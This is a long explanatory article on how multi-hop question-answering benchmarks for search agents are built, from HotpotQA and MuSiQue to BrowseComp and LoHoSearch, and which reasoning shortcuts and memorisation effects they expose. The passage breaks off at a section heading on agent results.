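# Multi-hop question-answering benchmarks for search agents: how the tasks are built and which failures they expose

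## What a multi-hop question is and how a search agent answers one

A multi-hop question is one that takes two or more facts from different places to answer. Researchers collect these questions and their answers into benchmarks, which are standardized tests for comparing language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Older benchmarks, such as *HotpotQA* (2018), mostly tested whether a model could combine facts from passages supplied with the question. In newer ones, the model gets a search engine and must find the passages itself. A language model that works this way is called a search agent. It repeatedly runs a search or opens a page, reads the result and decides what to do next.

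### Hops and how they fit together

A hop is one lookup or inference step in the chain that leads from a question to its answer. The word is looser than it sounds. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, point out that in tests over many documents a hop usually means a move from one document to another, while in tests over a single long document it can mean a move between sections. Their own definition leaves the unit open. Take a question q and a set C of contexts, where a context may be a sentence, a document or an entry in a knowledge graph (a network of entities joined by relations). An answer a is a multi-hop answer if there is a subset P of C such that

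|P| > 1 and P ⊨ (a answers q),

that is, if several contexts together establish the answer. If no such subset exists, the correct output is that the question has no answer. Put the members of P in order, so that each leads to the next, and every step is a hop.

*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which each hop must take evidence from a new document, so five facts from one page count as one hop. Because definitions differ, hop counts from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

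The facts can depend on each other in different ways, and this affects the search more than the number of facts does. In a chain, the second lookup needs the first answer. In an example from the survey by Mavi and colleagues, the question is who was president of the United States in the year Mike Tyson announced his retirement. The searcher can't write a useful second query until it has the year. Researchers call this intermediate answer a bridge entity and the question a bridge question.

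The lookups in a comparison question are independent. To find out whether Argentina or Brazil has won more soccer World Cups, a searcher can look up the two countries in either order or at the same time, and needs both results only for the last step, comparing them.

A question with joint conditions, which the literature calls intersection, describes one unknown thing in several ways. Many people have won an Olympic medal and many have won a Nobel prize, but only Philip Noel-Baker has won both. A searcher can take the conditions in any order, but a good one will start with the Nobel laureates because that list is much shorter.

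Benchmarks mix these structures. *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (2019) reports a manual classification of 200 *HotpotQA* questions. Sixteen did not need multiple hops. Of the other 184, 47% were chains, 23% were joint conditions, 22% were comparisons, and 8% were none of these. A question can also nest one structure in another. For example, to find which of two films has the older director, a searcher must follow a short chain from each film to its director's birth date, then compare the dates.

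Chains are hard to plan for. An agent can save time by first splitting a question into sub-questions and then searching for all of them at once. In *Deep Research*, a survey of such systems, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that this assumes the sub-questions are independent. In a chain, later sub-questions depend on earlier answers, so they may be unanswerable as first written.

### One question, from first query to answer

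Suppose someone asks: in what year did the architect of the Halvorsen Lighthouse die? (The lighthouse and everyone connected with it are invented.)

The agent first searches for "Halvorsen Lighthouse architect" and gets five results. One describes Erik Sand's 1958 rebuilding of the lighthouse, and another contains the phrase "M. Lind's tower of 1912". The model infers that "the architect" more likely means the original designer, so the agent opens the page with Lind's name. That page gives the full name, Marta Lind, which completes the first hop.

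The second query, "Marta Lind architect died", returns results for both the architect and a politician of the same name. The agent opens the architect's biography, which mentions the lighthouse and gives 1934 as the year of death. The agent answers "1934".

This took two hops and four tool calls. The question determines the number of hops, but the number of calls can vary between runs, and one difficult hop can easily take thirty.

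### The agent's loop and its parts

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, write the procedure down formally. At step t the model receives the history h, which holds the question and all earlier reasoning, tool calls and results. From this it produces a piece of reasoning τ and an action a:

(τₜ, aₜ) ~ π(· | hₜ)

Here π is the model, treated as a probability distribution over what to write next. If the action is a tool call, the result is added to the history and the loop runs again, but an answer ends the run. Researchers call this pattern ReAct. The full record of reasoning, calls and results is the trajectory.

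The model only writes text. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) records how some open agents use that text to run searches. The model writes its query between two markers. A surrounding program, often called the harness, recognizes the markers, runs the query and pastes the results into the text, and the model continues writing from there.

A search agent needs few tools. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces them to search, fetch and stop. The search tool takes a query and returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets. The fetch tool takes an address and returns the text of the page. Agents rely heavily on the snippets. Across the six agents that Liu and Zhu tested, the median number of searches per question ranged from 14 to 33, while the median number of pages opened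 ranged from one to three. The snippets in that test were long, however, at up to 512 tokens, or several hundred words.

Every result is added to the history, which can outgrow the context window, the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. In the same experiments, Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent, ended 38% of its runs with no answer, overwhelmingly because the window had overflowed. Some harnesses intervene before this happens. The one in *VGR-Searcher* (2026) ends the search and prompts the model for a final answer once fewer than 10,240 of 262,144 tokens remain.

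The last part is the call budget, a cap that the experimenter sets on tool calls, turns or time. Liu and Zhu allowed 128 turns and 150 minutes per question, while *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) compares budgets of 5, 10 and 20 calls. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, gives an agent 20 turns, 200,000 tokens and 30 points, and deducts points for each action. Reading one section of a paper uses 5 points, so reading six would use all 30. An agent that runs out before answering scores zero on that question. A benchmark score therefore measures a model together with its tools and budget.

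### What the model already knows

Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from training without looking anything up. It is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge is useful to users, but it makes search skill harder to measure. A model that remembers who was president when Tyson retired can answer that question without tools, so its correct answer is not evidence that it can search. If it remembers only the year he retired, the two-hop question becomes a one-hop question.

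Some agents barely search. Pezzuti and colleagues tested Search-R1, an agent trained to decide when to search, on the 7,405 questions of a *HotpotQA* test set. The version with a 3-billion-parameter model made about 300 searches in total, while the 7-billion-parameter version made more than 18,000.

The usual way to check whether a model can answer from memory is a closed-book run, in which it gets the same questions but no tools. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) describes an experiment that needed one fixed model to write answers from evidence that other models had gathered. Without any evidence, a DeepSeek model matched the reference answer exactly on 36.65% of 3,869 questions. The experimenters chose Qwen3-32B instead because its score was lower, at 18.58%, though it still answered nearly one question in five without evidence.

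Harder questions make models less likely to answer correctly without searching, but don't prevent it. The questions in BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark, have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of them without tools, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. Five other models solved between roughly 20% and 26%.

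Subtracting a model's closed-book score from its score with tools is probably too simple a way to measure what search contributes. In another experiment, *LiveBrowseComp* left the search tool working but removed every document that supported the right answer. If memory and search simply added up, the models should have fallen back to their closed-book scores. Instead they averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without tools, because fruitless searching led them away from answers they could otherwise have given.

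The trajectories support the same conclusion. More than half of the agents' queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. The agents often guessed first and then searched to check the guess. This may be a good way to get a user an answer, but as a measure of finding things out, it overstates the ability of a model that already knows a lot.

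One remedy is to ask about facts too new for the model to have learned. Each of the 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depends on something published in the 90 days before its construction. Every model scored below 2% without search, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed similar effort on both. This remedy becomes less effective as newer models train on newer text.

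### Deep, wide and report tasks

Benchmarks for search agents include deep tasks, which are hard because it takes many steps to find a single hidden fact, and wide tasks, which are hard because the agent must fill in a whole table without missing anything. *DeepWideSearch* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with electric cars. Its example of a deep question asks for the best-selling model of whichever company had the fastest monthly sales growth in August 2025. Its wide question names the company, Geely, and asks for the prices and ranges of its three best-selling new models.

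Each lookup in the wide question is easier, but wide tasks can be very large. In WideSearch, a benchmark of this kind, the average table holds about 450 pieces of information, although finding each entity takes only 1.24 search steps on average. Reaching a single answer in GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants that Lan and colleagues class as deep, takes 7.73 steps. Agents also do badly on tasks that are both wide and deep. When Lan and colleagues built tables whose entries each had to be tracked down through several hops, the best agent as of October 2025 got 2.39% of the tables entirely right.

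Report tasks ask for a long written answer with citations, such as a market analysis. No single string is correct, so a person or, often, another language model has to judge quality. *QUEST* (2026) separates tasks on this basis into objective ones, whose outputs a grader can check against evidence, and open-ended ones, which need judgment. Reports also call for work that a hidden-fact question hardly involves, such as reconciling sources that disagree, which Yu and colleagues stress.

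### Why one wrong hop spoils the answer

If the agent in the lighthouse example had settled on Erik Sand, who rebuilt the lighthouse, it could still have completed the second hop without a mistake. It would have found a reliable biography, read off the correct year of Sand's death and cited the page. The answer would still be wrong, because later steps in a chain take earlier results as given.

Yadav and colleagues saw this pattern when they annotated the reasoning of six models on questions that came with their documents. Correct final answers came almost exclusively from runs in which every hop was right. The clearest exception was DeepSeek-R1, which was often right despite faulty reasoning on one of the harder datasets. A wrong hop is also less likely to change the final answer when the question isn't a chain. In a comparison question, for example, an agent that undercounts Argentina's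 World Cups by one will still answer "Brazil".

For a chain, the simplest arithmetic supposes that each of N hops succeeds with the same probability p, that hops fail independently, and that nobody ever repairs an error. Then

P(all hops correct) = pᴺ.

With p = 0.9 and five hops this gives 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. An agent that gets nine lookups in ten right would fail about four questions in ten. The formula also runs backwards. Under the same assumptions, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) spells out, the longest chain that an agent completes with probability s is

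H = ln s / ln p.

An agent that gets each hop right with probability p = 0.9 has an even chance of completing a chain of between six and seven hops. At p = 0.99, the chain can be about 69 hops long. The nine-point gain would look modest on a one-hop test, but it makes the chain the agent can complete half the time about ten times as long.

These assumptions are doubtful. One is that each hop succeeds or fails independently of the others. If nine questions in ten were easy at every hop and the tenth was hard at every hop, an agent could get 90% of single hops right and also 90% of whole chains. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) reports both single-step and whole-sequence results, though for dependent software calls rather than search. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks. If subtasks were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-subtask sequences, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because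 the grading skipped some intermediate checks, and part because a model that handles the early steps of a task tends to handle the later ones.

Correcting errors matters at least as much. An agent that catches and fixes half of its wrong hops raises its effective per-hop success rate, p, from 0.9 to 0.95, and its five-hop success rate from 0.59 to 0.77. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) works through a longer example with made-up but reasonable numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming irreversible. Without correction, a run has about a 5% chance of being error-free after 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of correcting an existing error at each step, that rises to about 60%.

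## Building questions by joining single facts

The most direct way to make a multi-hop question is to take two facts that share an entity and ask one question that needs both. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers used this method to build three large question sets from Wikipedia: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The sets predate search agents, but researchers now use them to test such agents. They withhold the passages that came with each question and give the agent a searchable copy of Wikipedia instead.

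### Questions from links and templates

Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote the questions in *HotpotQA*. In pilot studies, the team gave them arbitrary groups of paragraphs, but most groups allowed no sensible question that joined them. The team then used Wikipedia's links to choose paragraphs. If the opening paragraph of one article links to a second article, the subject of the second can usually serve as the bridge entity. For instance, a worker given paragraphs about Radiohead and Thom Yorke can ask when Radiohead's singer was born. Countries and highly technical subjects made poor bridges, so the team allowed only hand-picked kinds of page.

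About three-quarters of the paragraph pairs came from links. For the rest, a program picked two entities from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains, and a worker wrote a question comparing them. Some of these are yes/no questions, included to make readers use both articles. For example, the article on Iron Maiden is enough to tell whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC is from the UK, but a reader needs both articles to tell whether the bands come from the same country. Workers also marked the sentences that support each answer. The finished set has 112,779 questions.

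Systems can attempt the questions in two settings. In the distractor setting, they get the two paragraphs that the worker saw, known as gold paragraphs, mixed with eight irrelevant ones that share words with the question. In the full-wiki setting, they have to search the opening paragraphs of more than five million articles.

The usual score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If P is the share of the system's answer that appears in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference that appears in the system's answer, then

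F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Answering "President Barack Obama" when the reference is "Barack Obama" earns an F1 score of 0.8, or 80 on the 100-point scale that most papers use. The first system that *HotpotQA* tested scored 59.0 in the distractor setting and 34.4 in the full-wiki setting. Nearly all of the drop came from bridge questions, where the system's development-set score fell from 59.1 to 30.4. Its score on comparison questions fell by only about four points, because those questions usually name both things to look up.

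Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) replaced the crowdworkers with a program in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*. Their dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, draws on Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that stores facts as triples. One triple records that Summit Entertainment distributed the film *La La Land*, and another that Bernd Eichinger founded Summit Entertainment. The program joins the two through the company they share, called the bridge entity, and fills in a template to ask who founded the company that distributed the film. It accepts a pair only if the first Wikipedia page mentions the bridge entity but not the answer, and the second page mentions the answer.

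The program also applies 28 logical rules, such as "a father's father is a paternal grandfather." A question about someone's paternal grandfather names only one relation, so the reader has to work out that answering it takes two lookups.

Each of the 192,606 questions comes with its triples, so a grader can check the reasoning path as well as the answer. On 100 test questions, the baseline model scored 58.5 F1 for its answers but only 16.7 for the triples behind them, while graduate students averaged 82.3 and 75.6. The program sometimes matches a triple to a sentence that doesn't support it, because it checks only that a name appears on the page. For example, Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as Rakel Dink's spouse, but in the matching Wikipedia sentence his name appears only as part of the Hrant Dink Foundation, which she heads. Ho and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in eight of 100 questions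 checked by hand.

### When one paragraph is enough

The *HotpotQA* team estimated from a sample of 100 questions that about 6% of the dataset's questions could be answered from one paragraph. Two studies in 2019 suggested that the share was far higher.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that could not combine information from different paragraphs. It processed each of the ten paragraphs separately, produced an answer from each, and estimated the probability that the paragraph held no answer. Its final answer came from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. The model scored 67.1 F1, while the best multi-hop systems of the time scored just under 70.

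The team then ran the same test on graduate students, who answered 200 bridge questions with one of the two gold paragraphs missing. They scored 82.1 F1, compared with 87.4 for a different group who saw all ten paragraphs.

For example, one question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain Congolese reserve was established to protect. The intended route goes from the reserve to the bonobo, and from the bonobo to its old name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, and the distractors contain nothing else of the expected answer type, so a reader can ignore the reserve and look for an animal with a former name. When Min and colleagues cut every question to five words, starting at the question word, their model still scored 52.1.

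They also sorted 100 bridge questions by hand. Only 27 needed both hops. In 35, the distractors were too weak to rule out a shortcut, and 26 contained a redundant clue, so part of the question was enough to identify the answer. Eight were plain one-hop questions, and four had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

The 34 questions with redundant clues or a single hop stay easy wherever a search agent looks. The 35 with weak distractors may become real two-hop questions when the agent searches all of Wikipedia, where it will find many animals with former names. This is probably why *HotpotQA* has lasted longer as a search test than as a reading test. When Min and colleagues ran their one-paragraph model on the full-wiki setting, it scored only about 38. Much of the difficulty was finding the right page. For example, a search for the words of the bonobo question does not return the bonobo article.

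Better distractors were hard to find. When the team replaced the old ones with paragraphs that their own model mistook for the answer's source, the model's score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but it recovered to 60.1 after retraining on questions with the new distractors.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scored each sentence separately against the question and had to pick one that contained the answer. It succeeded on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random picks. On WikiHop, an earlier multiple-choice set that also draws on linked Wikipedia documents, it reached 66.1%. Shared words explain some of these successes. One question asks where the hotel company connected to the Oberoi family has its head office. The sentence with the answer, Delhi, contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office",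 so a model can match it to the question without identifying how the family and the company are related.

Picking the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, so this test somewhat overstates what a one-hop system can do. The paper's other test is stronger evidence. A model given only a WikiHop question and its answer options, with no documents, chose correctly 59.7% of the time. Published systems that used the documents scored between 56.0% and 64.8%.

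Ho and colleagues knew of these results and discarded templates that produced one-hop comparison questions. A one-hop model still solved 154,878 of their 192,606 questions, about 80%. They put all the solved questions in the training data and drew the development and test questions from the rest.

### How MuSiQue removes the shortcuts

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, asked when a model would do worse by taking a shortcut. A model that gets each hop right with probability p completes k hops with probability pᵏ. Suppose it can also answer the last sub-question without knowing the earlier answers, with probability r regardless of the number of hops. With p = 0.9, the model completes four hops about 66% of the time, so it does better by skipping to the last sub-question if r is above 0.66. A good question set therefore needs r < pᵏ.

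To get there, the team set two conditions. Let M be a strong question-answering model, C the supplied paragraphs, and qⱼ → qᵢ a link in which sub-question qᵢ uses the answer aⱼ. Then

M(qᵢ with aⱼ removed; C) ≠ aᵢ for every link, and

M(qᵢ; no paragraphs) ≠ aᵢ for every sub-question.

The first condition means the model fails without the earlier answer, and the second means it fails without reading the text. One published example, about a man named Billy Giles, shows how the construction works.

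The team started with single-hop questions from five existing Wikipedia-based datasets. Errors add up when questions are joined, so the team first dropped any question that five trained models all got completely wrong, assuming its label was probably mistaken. A program then searched for pairs in which the answer to one question is a named entity that appears in the other. For example, one question asks where Billy Giles died (Belfast), and another asks which part of the UK Belfast is in (Northern Ireland). The two questions must come from different paragraphs, and automatic checks confirm that "Belfast" means the same place in both.

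The program then filters out questions that models can answer through shortcuts. It blanks out "Belfast" in the second question, which now asks which part of the UK an unnamed place is in. Trained models try to answer it from the right paragraph mixed with nine others. If they still tend to find the answer, the program discards the question. For the first question in each pair, models try to answer without any paragraphs, and the program keeps the question if their answers average below 0.5 F1. The filter kept 26.5% of second questions and 74.5% of first questions.

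The program can now join surviving pairs that share a question. A third question asks for the currency of Northern Ireland, and its answer is the pound sterling, so the chain is

Billy Giles → Belfast → Northern Ireland → pound sterling.

A crowdworker sees the three sub-questions with their paragraphs, confirms that the links are right, and writes one question, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" Questions in the set can have any of six structures, with two to four hops, and some structures branch. In one branching example, the solver must separately find which continent Aruba is in and which country Prazeres is in, then use both answers to identify Brazil.

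MuSiQue's training set shares no sub-question, answer or supporting paragraph with its development and test sets. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. The distractors are paragraphs that answer other questions in the pool, so a paragraph's style doesn't reveal whether it is relevant. A model given the paragraphs without the question scored 67.6 F1 at identifying the supporting ones on HotpotQA and zero on MuSiQue.

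Finally, the program makes an unanswerable version of each question. It keeps the wording but picks one sub-question and removes every paragraph that contains its answer. A system then has to decide whether the question can be answered, a skill that later benchmarks test in search agents. It earns no credit for a pair if it misjudges either version. Under this rule, the score of a one-paragraph model fell from 35.7 to 2.3, while the best multi-hop model fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

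MuSiQue has 24,814 answerable questions, about two-thirds of them with two hops. People scored 78.0 F1 on a sample, and the best model scored 49.8 on the development questions, a gap of 28 points. The gap on 2WikiMultiHopQA was between three and four points. Trivedi and colleagues report an overall threefold increase in the gap over earlier sets. Shortcuts are also much less useful on MuSiQue. Models that use only one paragraph scored 32.0 on it, compared with 64.8 on HotpotQA and 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

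The team then rebuilt the set, leaving out a different step each time. Removing the shortcut filter, for which MuSiQue is best known, raised the one-paragraph score from 32.0 to 59.2. Using an ordinary random split, which lets test material into the training set, raised it even more, from 32.0 to 85.1.

The team tested whether the filter made questions hard only for the kind of models used to build it. They ran an older type of neural network that had played no part in the filtering, and it did much worse, at 13.6. A more serious limit is that models can answer some hops from memory. To keep things simple, the team ran the no-paragraphs check only on the first question of each pair, so a model that already knows Belfast is in the UK can skip the middle hop and go from the first answer to the currency.

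The method can also produce strange questions. One asks when Napoleon occupied Vienna, but it identifies the city only as the place where Marie Antoinette's mother died, and Marie Antoinette only as the person who introduced the Louis XVI style at court. *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (2023) uses only MuSiQue's two-hop questions, on the grounds that many of the longer ones are unnatural and hard even for people to follow.

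### Bamboogle and FRAMES

Two smaller sets again used questions written by people. One of them, Bamboogle, has 125 two-hop questions. According to *OptiSet* (2026), they were chosen so that Wikipedia contains the evidence, but typing the whole question into a search engine often fails to produce the right answer. The searcher therefore has to break the question up. Bamboogle is too small for fine comparisons because each question is worth 0.8 points and a score of 50% has a margin of error of about nine points.

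FRAMES has 824 questions, each of which needs two to 15 Wikipedia articles, although about seven in ten need only two or three. Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, first tried having a language model write the questions. More than 30% of the model's questions and answers contained invented material, and it struggled to write questions that truly needed more than four articles. The team instead gave much the same instructions to human annotators. Three months later, annotators rechecked the answers and removed the 5.5% that were no longer true. They also added dates to questions whose answers could change.

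Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 40.8% of FRAMES questions correctly without search. It reached 66% when it could search over five rounds and had instructions on how to plan. When it was given all the right articles, it reached 72.9%, and about 80% of its remaining errors were on questions involving arithmetic, tables or a final conversion, such as turning a year into Roman numerals. A FRAMES score therefore depends on other abilities as well as search, and a low score does not necessarily mean that the agent failed to find its sources.

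### What the sets are used for in 2026

Much of their present value is as training data. MuSiQue is especially useful because it records how each question breaks down. Chen, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Searcher*, used 10,473 of its questions to teach small models to plan. The model proposes a list of sub-questions, a program matches them by meaning to the recorded ones, and the reward is

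R = 2m / (g + h),

where m is the number of matches, g the number of sub-questions proposed and h the number recorded. If two of three proposed sub-questions match a recorded list of three, the plan earns 4/6, or about 0.67. The team also drew on the training questions of all three large sets to produce 14,604 worked examples of search. In another use, *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) trains models on MuSiQue's sub-questions and then tests them on the 2,417 answerable development questions, with the paragraphs supplied and no searching.

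The sets are also still commonly used to test small models and retrieval methods, which choose the passages a model sees. *OptiSet* and *ConRAG* (2026) both use them this way. Small models still have much room to improve on these tests. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, a model with 7 billion parameters matched the reference answer on 3.1% of MuSiQue questions without retrieval, and on 22.6% with the best search method they list for it. A model this size can answer few of the questions from memory, so most of the difference between methods comes from how they search and use what they find.

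In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large model, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and ordinary command-line text-search tools. It answered 88% of HotpotQA questions, 82% of 2WikiMultiHopQA, 74% of MuSiQue and 80% of Bamboogle. The strongest of the smaller trained agents in the comparison, which had 14 billion parameters and used a conventional search index, scored 58%, 56%, 24% and 62%. The two systems differ in both model and search tool, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of either alone. Every score in the comparison is an even whole number, which suggests samples of about 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the 50-point gap on MuSiQue is far too big to be noise.

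At that level, much of the difference between strong models may have nothing to do with search. Models lose some points because of errors in the reference answers, like the eight mismatches in 100 that Ho and colleagues found. A model that learned a newer fact may also lose points for an answer that is correct today but wrong according to a 2018 page. Memory, on the other hand, raises scores without any search, since Wikipedia is a standard part of training text and the questions have been public for years. Krishna and colleagues warned of this problem in their own set, even though they had added calculations partly to make recall less useful.

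The form of the questions also makes them too easy for a strong searcher. Shi and colleagues object that most of these sets follow structured, linear paths, whereas real research involves ambiguity and false starts. The question about Billy Giles includes a name to search for and instructions for what to look up next. The paper introducing WebDetective, a later benchmark, criticizes this weakness in multi-hop questions more generally.

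## Building questions backwards from a hidden answer

A question writer can work backwards from an obscure answer by collecting facts about it, hiding the names in those facts, and asking what fits them all. The searcher then has no name like Billy Giles to start from.

In an invented example, the hidden answer is the album *Salt Hours*. The band recorded it at Fenwick Studio, Ada Holm produced it, and Tomas Reyl plays cello on it. A search for any of these names might turn up the album, so the question writer describes them instead: "Which album was recorded at a studio in a former cannery, had a producer who trained as a veterinarian, and features a cellist who once ran for parliament?"

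Someone who already has the answer can check it in a few lookups, but anyone else has to work out which studio, producer or cellist the question means from descriptions that make poor search queries. Researchers call replacing names with vaguer descriptions "obfuscation".

*SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to work backwards. Many older question sets were built by writing the question first and then looking for evidence. Starting from the evidence makes an unsupported answer less likely.

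### BrowseComp

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, is the best-known benchmark of this kind. Human experts wrote its 1,266 questions, checked them over several rounds and filtered out easy ones, according to *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *Iris* (2026), a paper on a pair of search agents, describes the task as identifying little-known things from several indirect clues that constrain one another. The answers are short, so grading is simple.

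However, it is hard to verify that a question has only one answer. A few lookups can confirm that *Salt Hours* fits the clues, but confirming that no other album does would mean checking every album.

Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *CMASS* when they audited questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection. They had agents look for support for every clue in a separate collection of 553 million documents, and found that some clues were inaccurate. They kept 80 questions, 37 of them unchanged. The other 43 did not necessarily contain errors, since an edit can also make up for a gap in the new collection. One agent searched for rival answers, and another checked the evidence for and against each one. The team doesn't claim to have proved that the answers are unique, because a proof would require checking all 553 million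 documents.

The audit also sorted the hops by whether the answer depends on them. About 70% were required, meaning the answer would be ambiguous without them. The rest only confirmed an answer that the other clues already determined. A confirming clue makes a question longer but not harder, and it may make it easier by giving the searcher another way to find the answer.

### Counting the candidates

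Zhao and colleagues, at the Chinese company Meituan, think that human question writers can't make such questions much harder. Writers tend to choose people and things they know, which are usually well known to others too, and they can't see how many other things share a given property. The team thinks these limits explain why agents' best scores on BrowseComp passed 90% in only about a year. In their own benchmark, LoHoSearch, released in June 2026, a program chooses the clues.

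They attribute difficulty mainly to search-space size (the number of candidates that fit a single clue) and structural complexity (the number of clues that must be combined to identify the answer). The number of hops also matters, but it is easy to control, and older sets such as MuSiQue already did so.

To count candidates, the team turned English Wikipedia into a graph. Each page is an entity, and each link in a page's body is an edge pointing to another entity. The graph has 7.62 million entities and 265 million edges, or about 35 links per page. Each entity has a type from Wikidata, such as album or person, and a popularity score, which is the number of links pointing to it. The program favors unpopular entities because a model is less likely to guess them.

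For a link from entity A to entity B, the search space is

S(A → B) = {e : type(e) = type(A) and e links to B},

that is, everything of A's type that also links to B. If A is *Salt Hours* and B is Fenwick Studio, the search space is every album whose page links to the studio. Suppose the graph gives these sets for the three names:

- Fenwick Studio: *Salt Hours*, *Low Tide*, *Glass Road*, *Winter Post*
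- Ada Holm: *Salt Hours*, *Low Tide*, *Kite Season*, *Old Harbor*
- Tomas Reyl: *Salt Hours*, *Glass Road*, *Kite Season*, *Nine Ferries*

Only *Salt Hours* is in all three sets, but any two sets share one other album. *Low Tide* fits the studio and the producer, *Glass Road* fits the studio and the cellist, and *Kite Season* fits the producer and the cellist. An agent that stops after two clues and guesses between the two remaining albums has an even chance of being wrong.

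The program searches for this pattern. It accepts N links from the answer only if the answer is the only candidate common to all N sets, any N − 1 of the sets share at least two candidates, and each set has more than τ members. This makes every clue necessary, so the rule should exclude clues that only confirm the answer, like those found in the BrowseComp audit. Zhao and colleagues set N = 3 and τ = 3, so the sets above are as small as the rule allows.

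An agent that knew the three names could quickly list the albums and find the overlap. The program therefore adds a second layer, describing each of the three entities through one or two further links, and each description must again fit several candidates. It might describe the studio as one that owns a theater organ and occupies a former cannery, which fits both Fenwick Studio and Marlow Studio, also invented. The agent then has to consider both studios until it can use the other clues to rule one out.

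This layer creates a new risk that the question will have two right answers, which would happen if an album from Marlow Studio also had Holm as producer and Reyl on cello. The program tries each stand-in, such as Marlow, together with the other two entities, and rejects the structure if the combination singles out an answer. As the paper words this rule, a combination that matched two albums would pass, although both would fit the question.

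One published LoHoSearch question with this structure asks for an album. The album includes singles from another album by a group formed on a television talent show, a track by a writer who shares a name with an award winner, and tracks by a producer who studied a certain academic discipline. The question describes the discipline, evidently social work, by its three classic methods, which are work with individuals, groups and communities. The answer is *The Best of No Angels*. An agent could still take a shortcut by guessing that an album of earlier singles is a greatest-hits collection and then checking talent-show groups one by one.

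### Questions that don't come apart

These structures are trees, whose branches meet only at the answer, so an agent can work on each branch separately. Of the 544 questions in LoHoSearch, 282 are trees. In the other 262, which Zhao and colleagues call graph-structured, the clues also link to one another. The trees average 7.9 entities and 6.9 links, while the graph-structured questions average 10 and 12.5.

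One of the graph-structured questions asks for a performer who toured with a certain musical group. The performer has appeared at an event where the group also performs, and recorded a comedy album at another event that once had the group as guest of honor. The answer is Joseph Scrimshaw. The group and the events would each help identify the other, so there is no obvious place to start.

To build such a structure, the program starts from the answer and adds one entity at a time, up to ten. At each step it gives priority to the entity with the most links to those already chosen, and to the links with the largest search spaces. It then searches the full graph for another set of entities with the same types and pattern of links, and accepts the structure only if it finds none. It also requires many decoys of the answer's type, so that an agent can't succeed by listing everything of that type.

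### Turning links into words

A link shows only that one page mentions another. To turn the link into a clue, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 reads the page and writes a vague description of the relation. An automatic check then tests whether a search engine could find the hidden entity from the description or a language model could infer it. The check covers each relation separately and then all of an entity's relations together, because several vague clues together can reveal the entity.

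The model then combines the descriptions into one question. A further check makes sure no information was lost or added, and a search agent confirms that the intended answer meets every condition.

Turning links into words weakens the graph's evidence that the answer is unique. The graph shows that only one album links to all three entities, but the question is about recording, producing and playing. A second album might fit the question without being counted, because Wikipedia pages don't link everything they mention and the web contains facts that Wikipedia lacks. The wording can also be stricter than the link. If *Low Tide* links to Ada Holm only because she reviewed it, the studio and producer clues are enough to identify *Salt Hours*, and the cellist clue is unnecessary.

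Several search agents of different ability attempt each question, and the team drops it if any of them finds another answer that fits. An agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 then attempts each remaining question several times, and the team drops those the agent repeatedly gets right. Professional annotators review the rest. They passed 75.5% unchanged and 22.3% after small changes in wording, and discarded 2.2%.

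Other teams make different choices about how vague a description should be. *Iris* describes a method for producing training questions in which a description must omit the entity's name and aliases but still identify it uniquely. In LoHoSearch, descriptions of the entities between the clues and the answer must instead fit several candidates. The *Iris* rule lets an agent resolve each entity before moving on, which makes the question easier but the answer less likely to be ambiguous. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which describes an agent for medical questions, has a model review its own rewrites over several rounds and check, among other things, whether hiding a name has made the answer ambiguous.

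### How agents did on LoHoSearch

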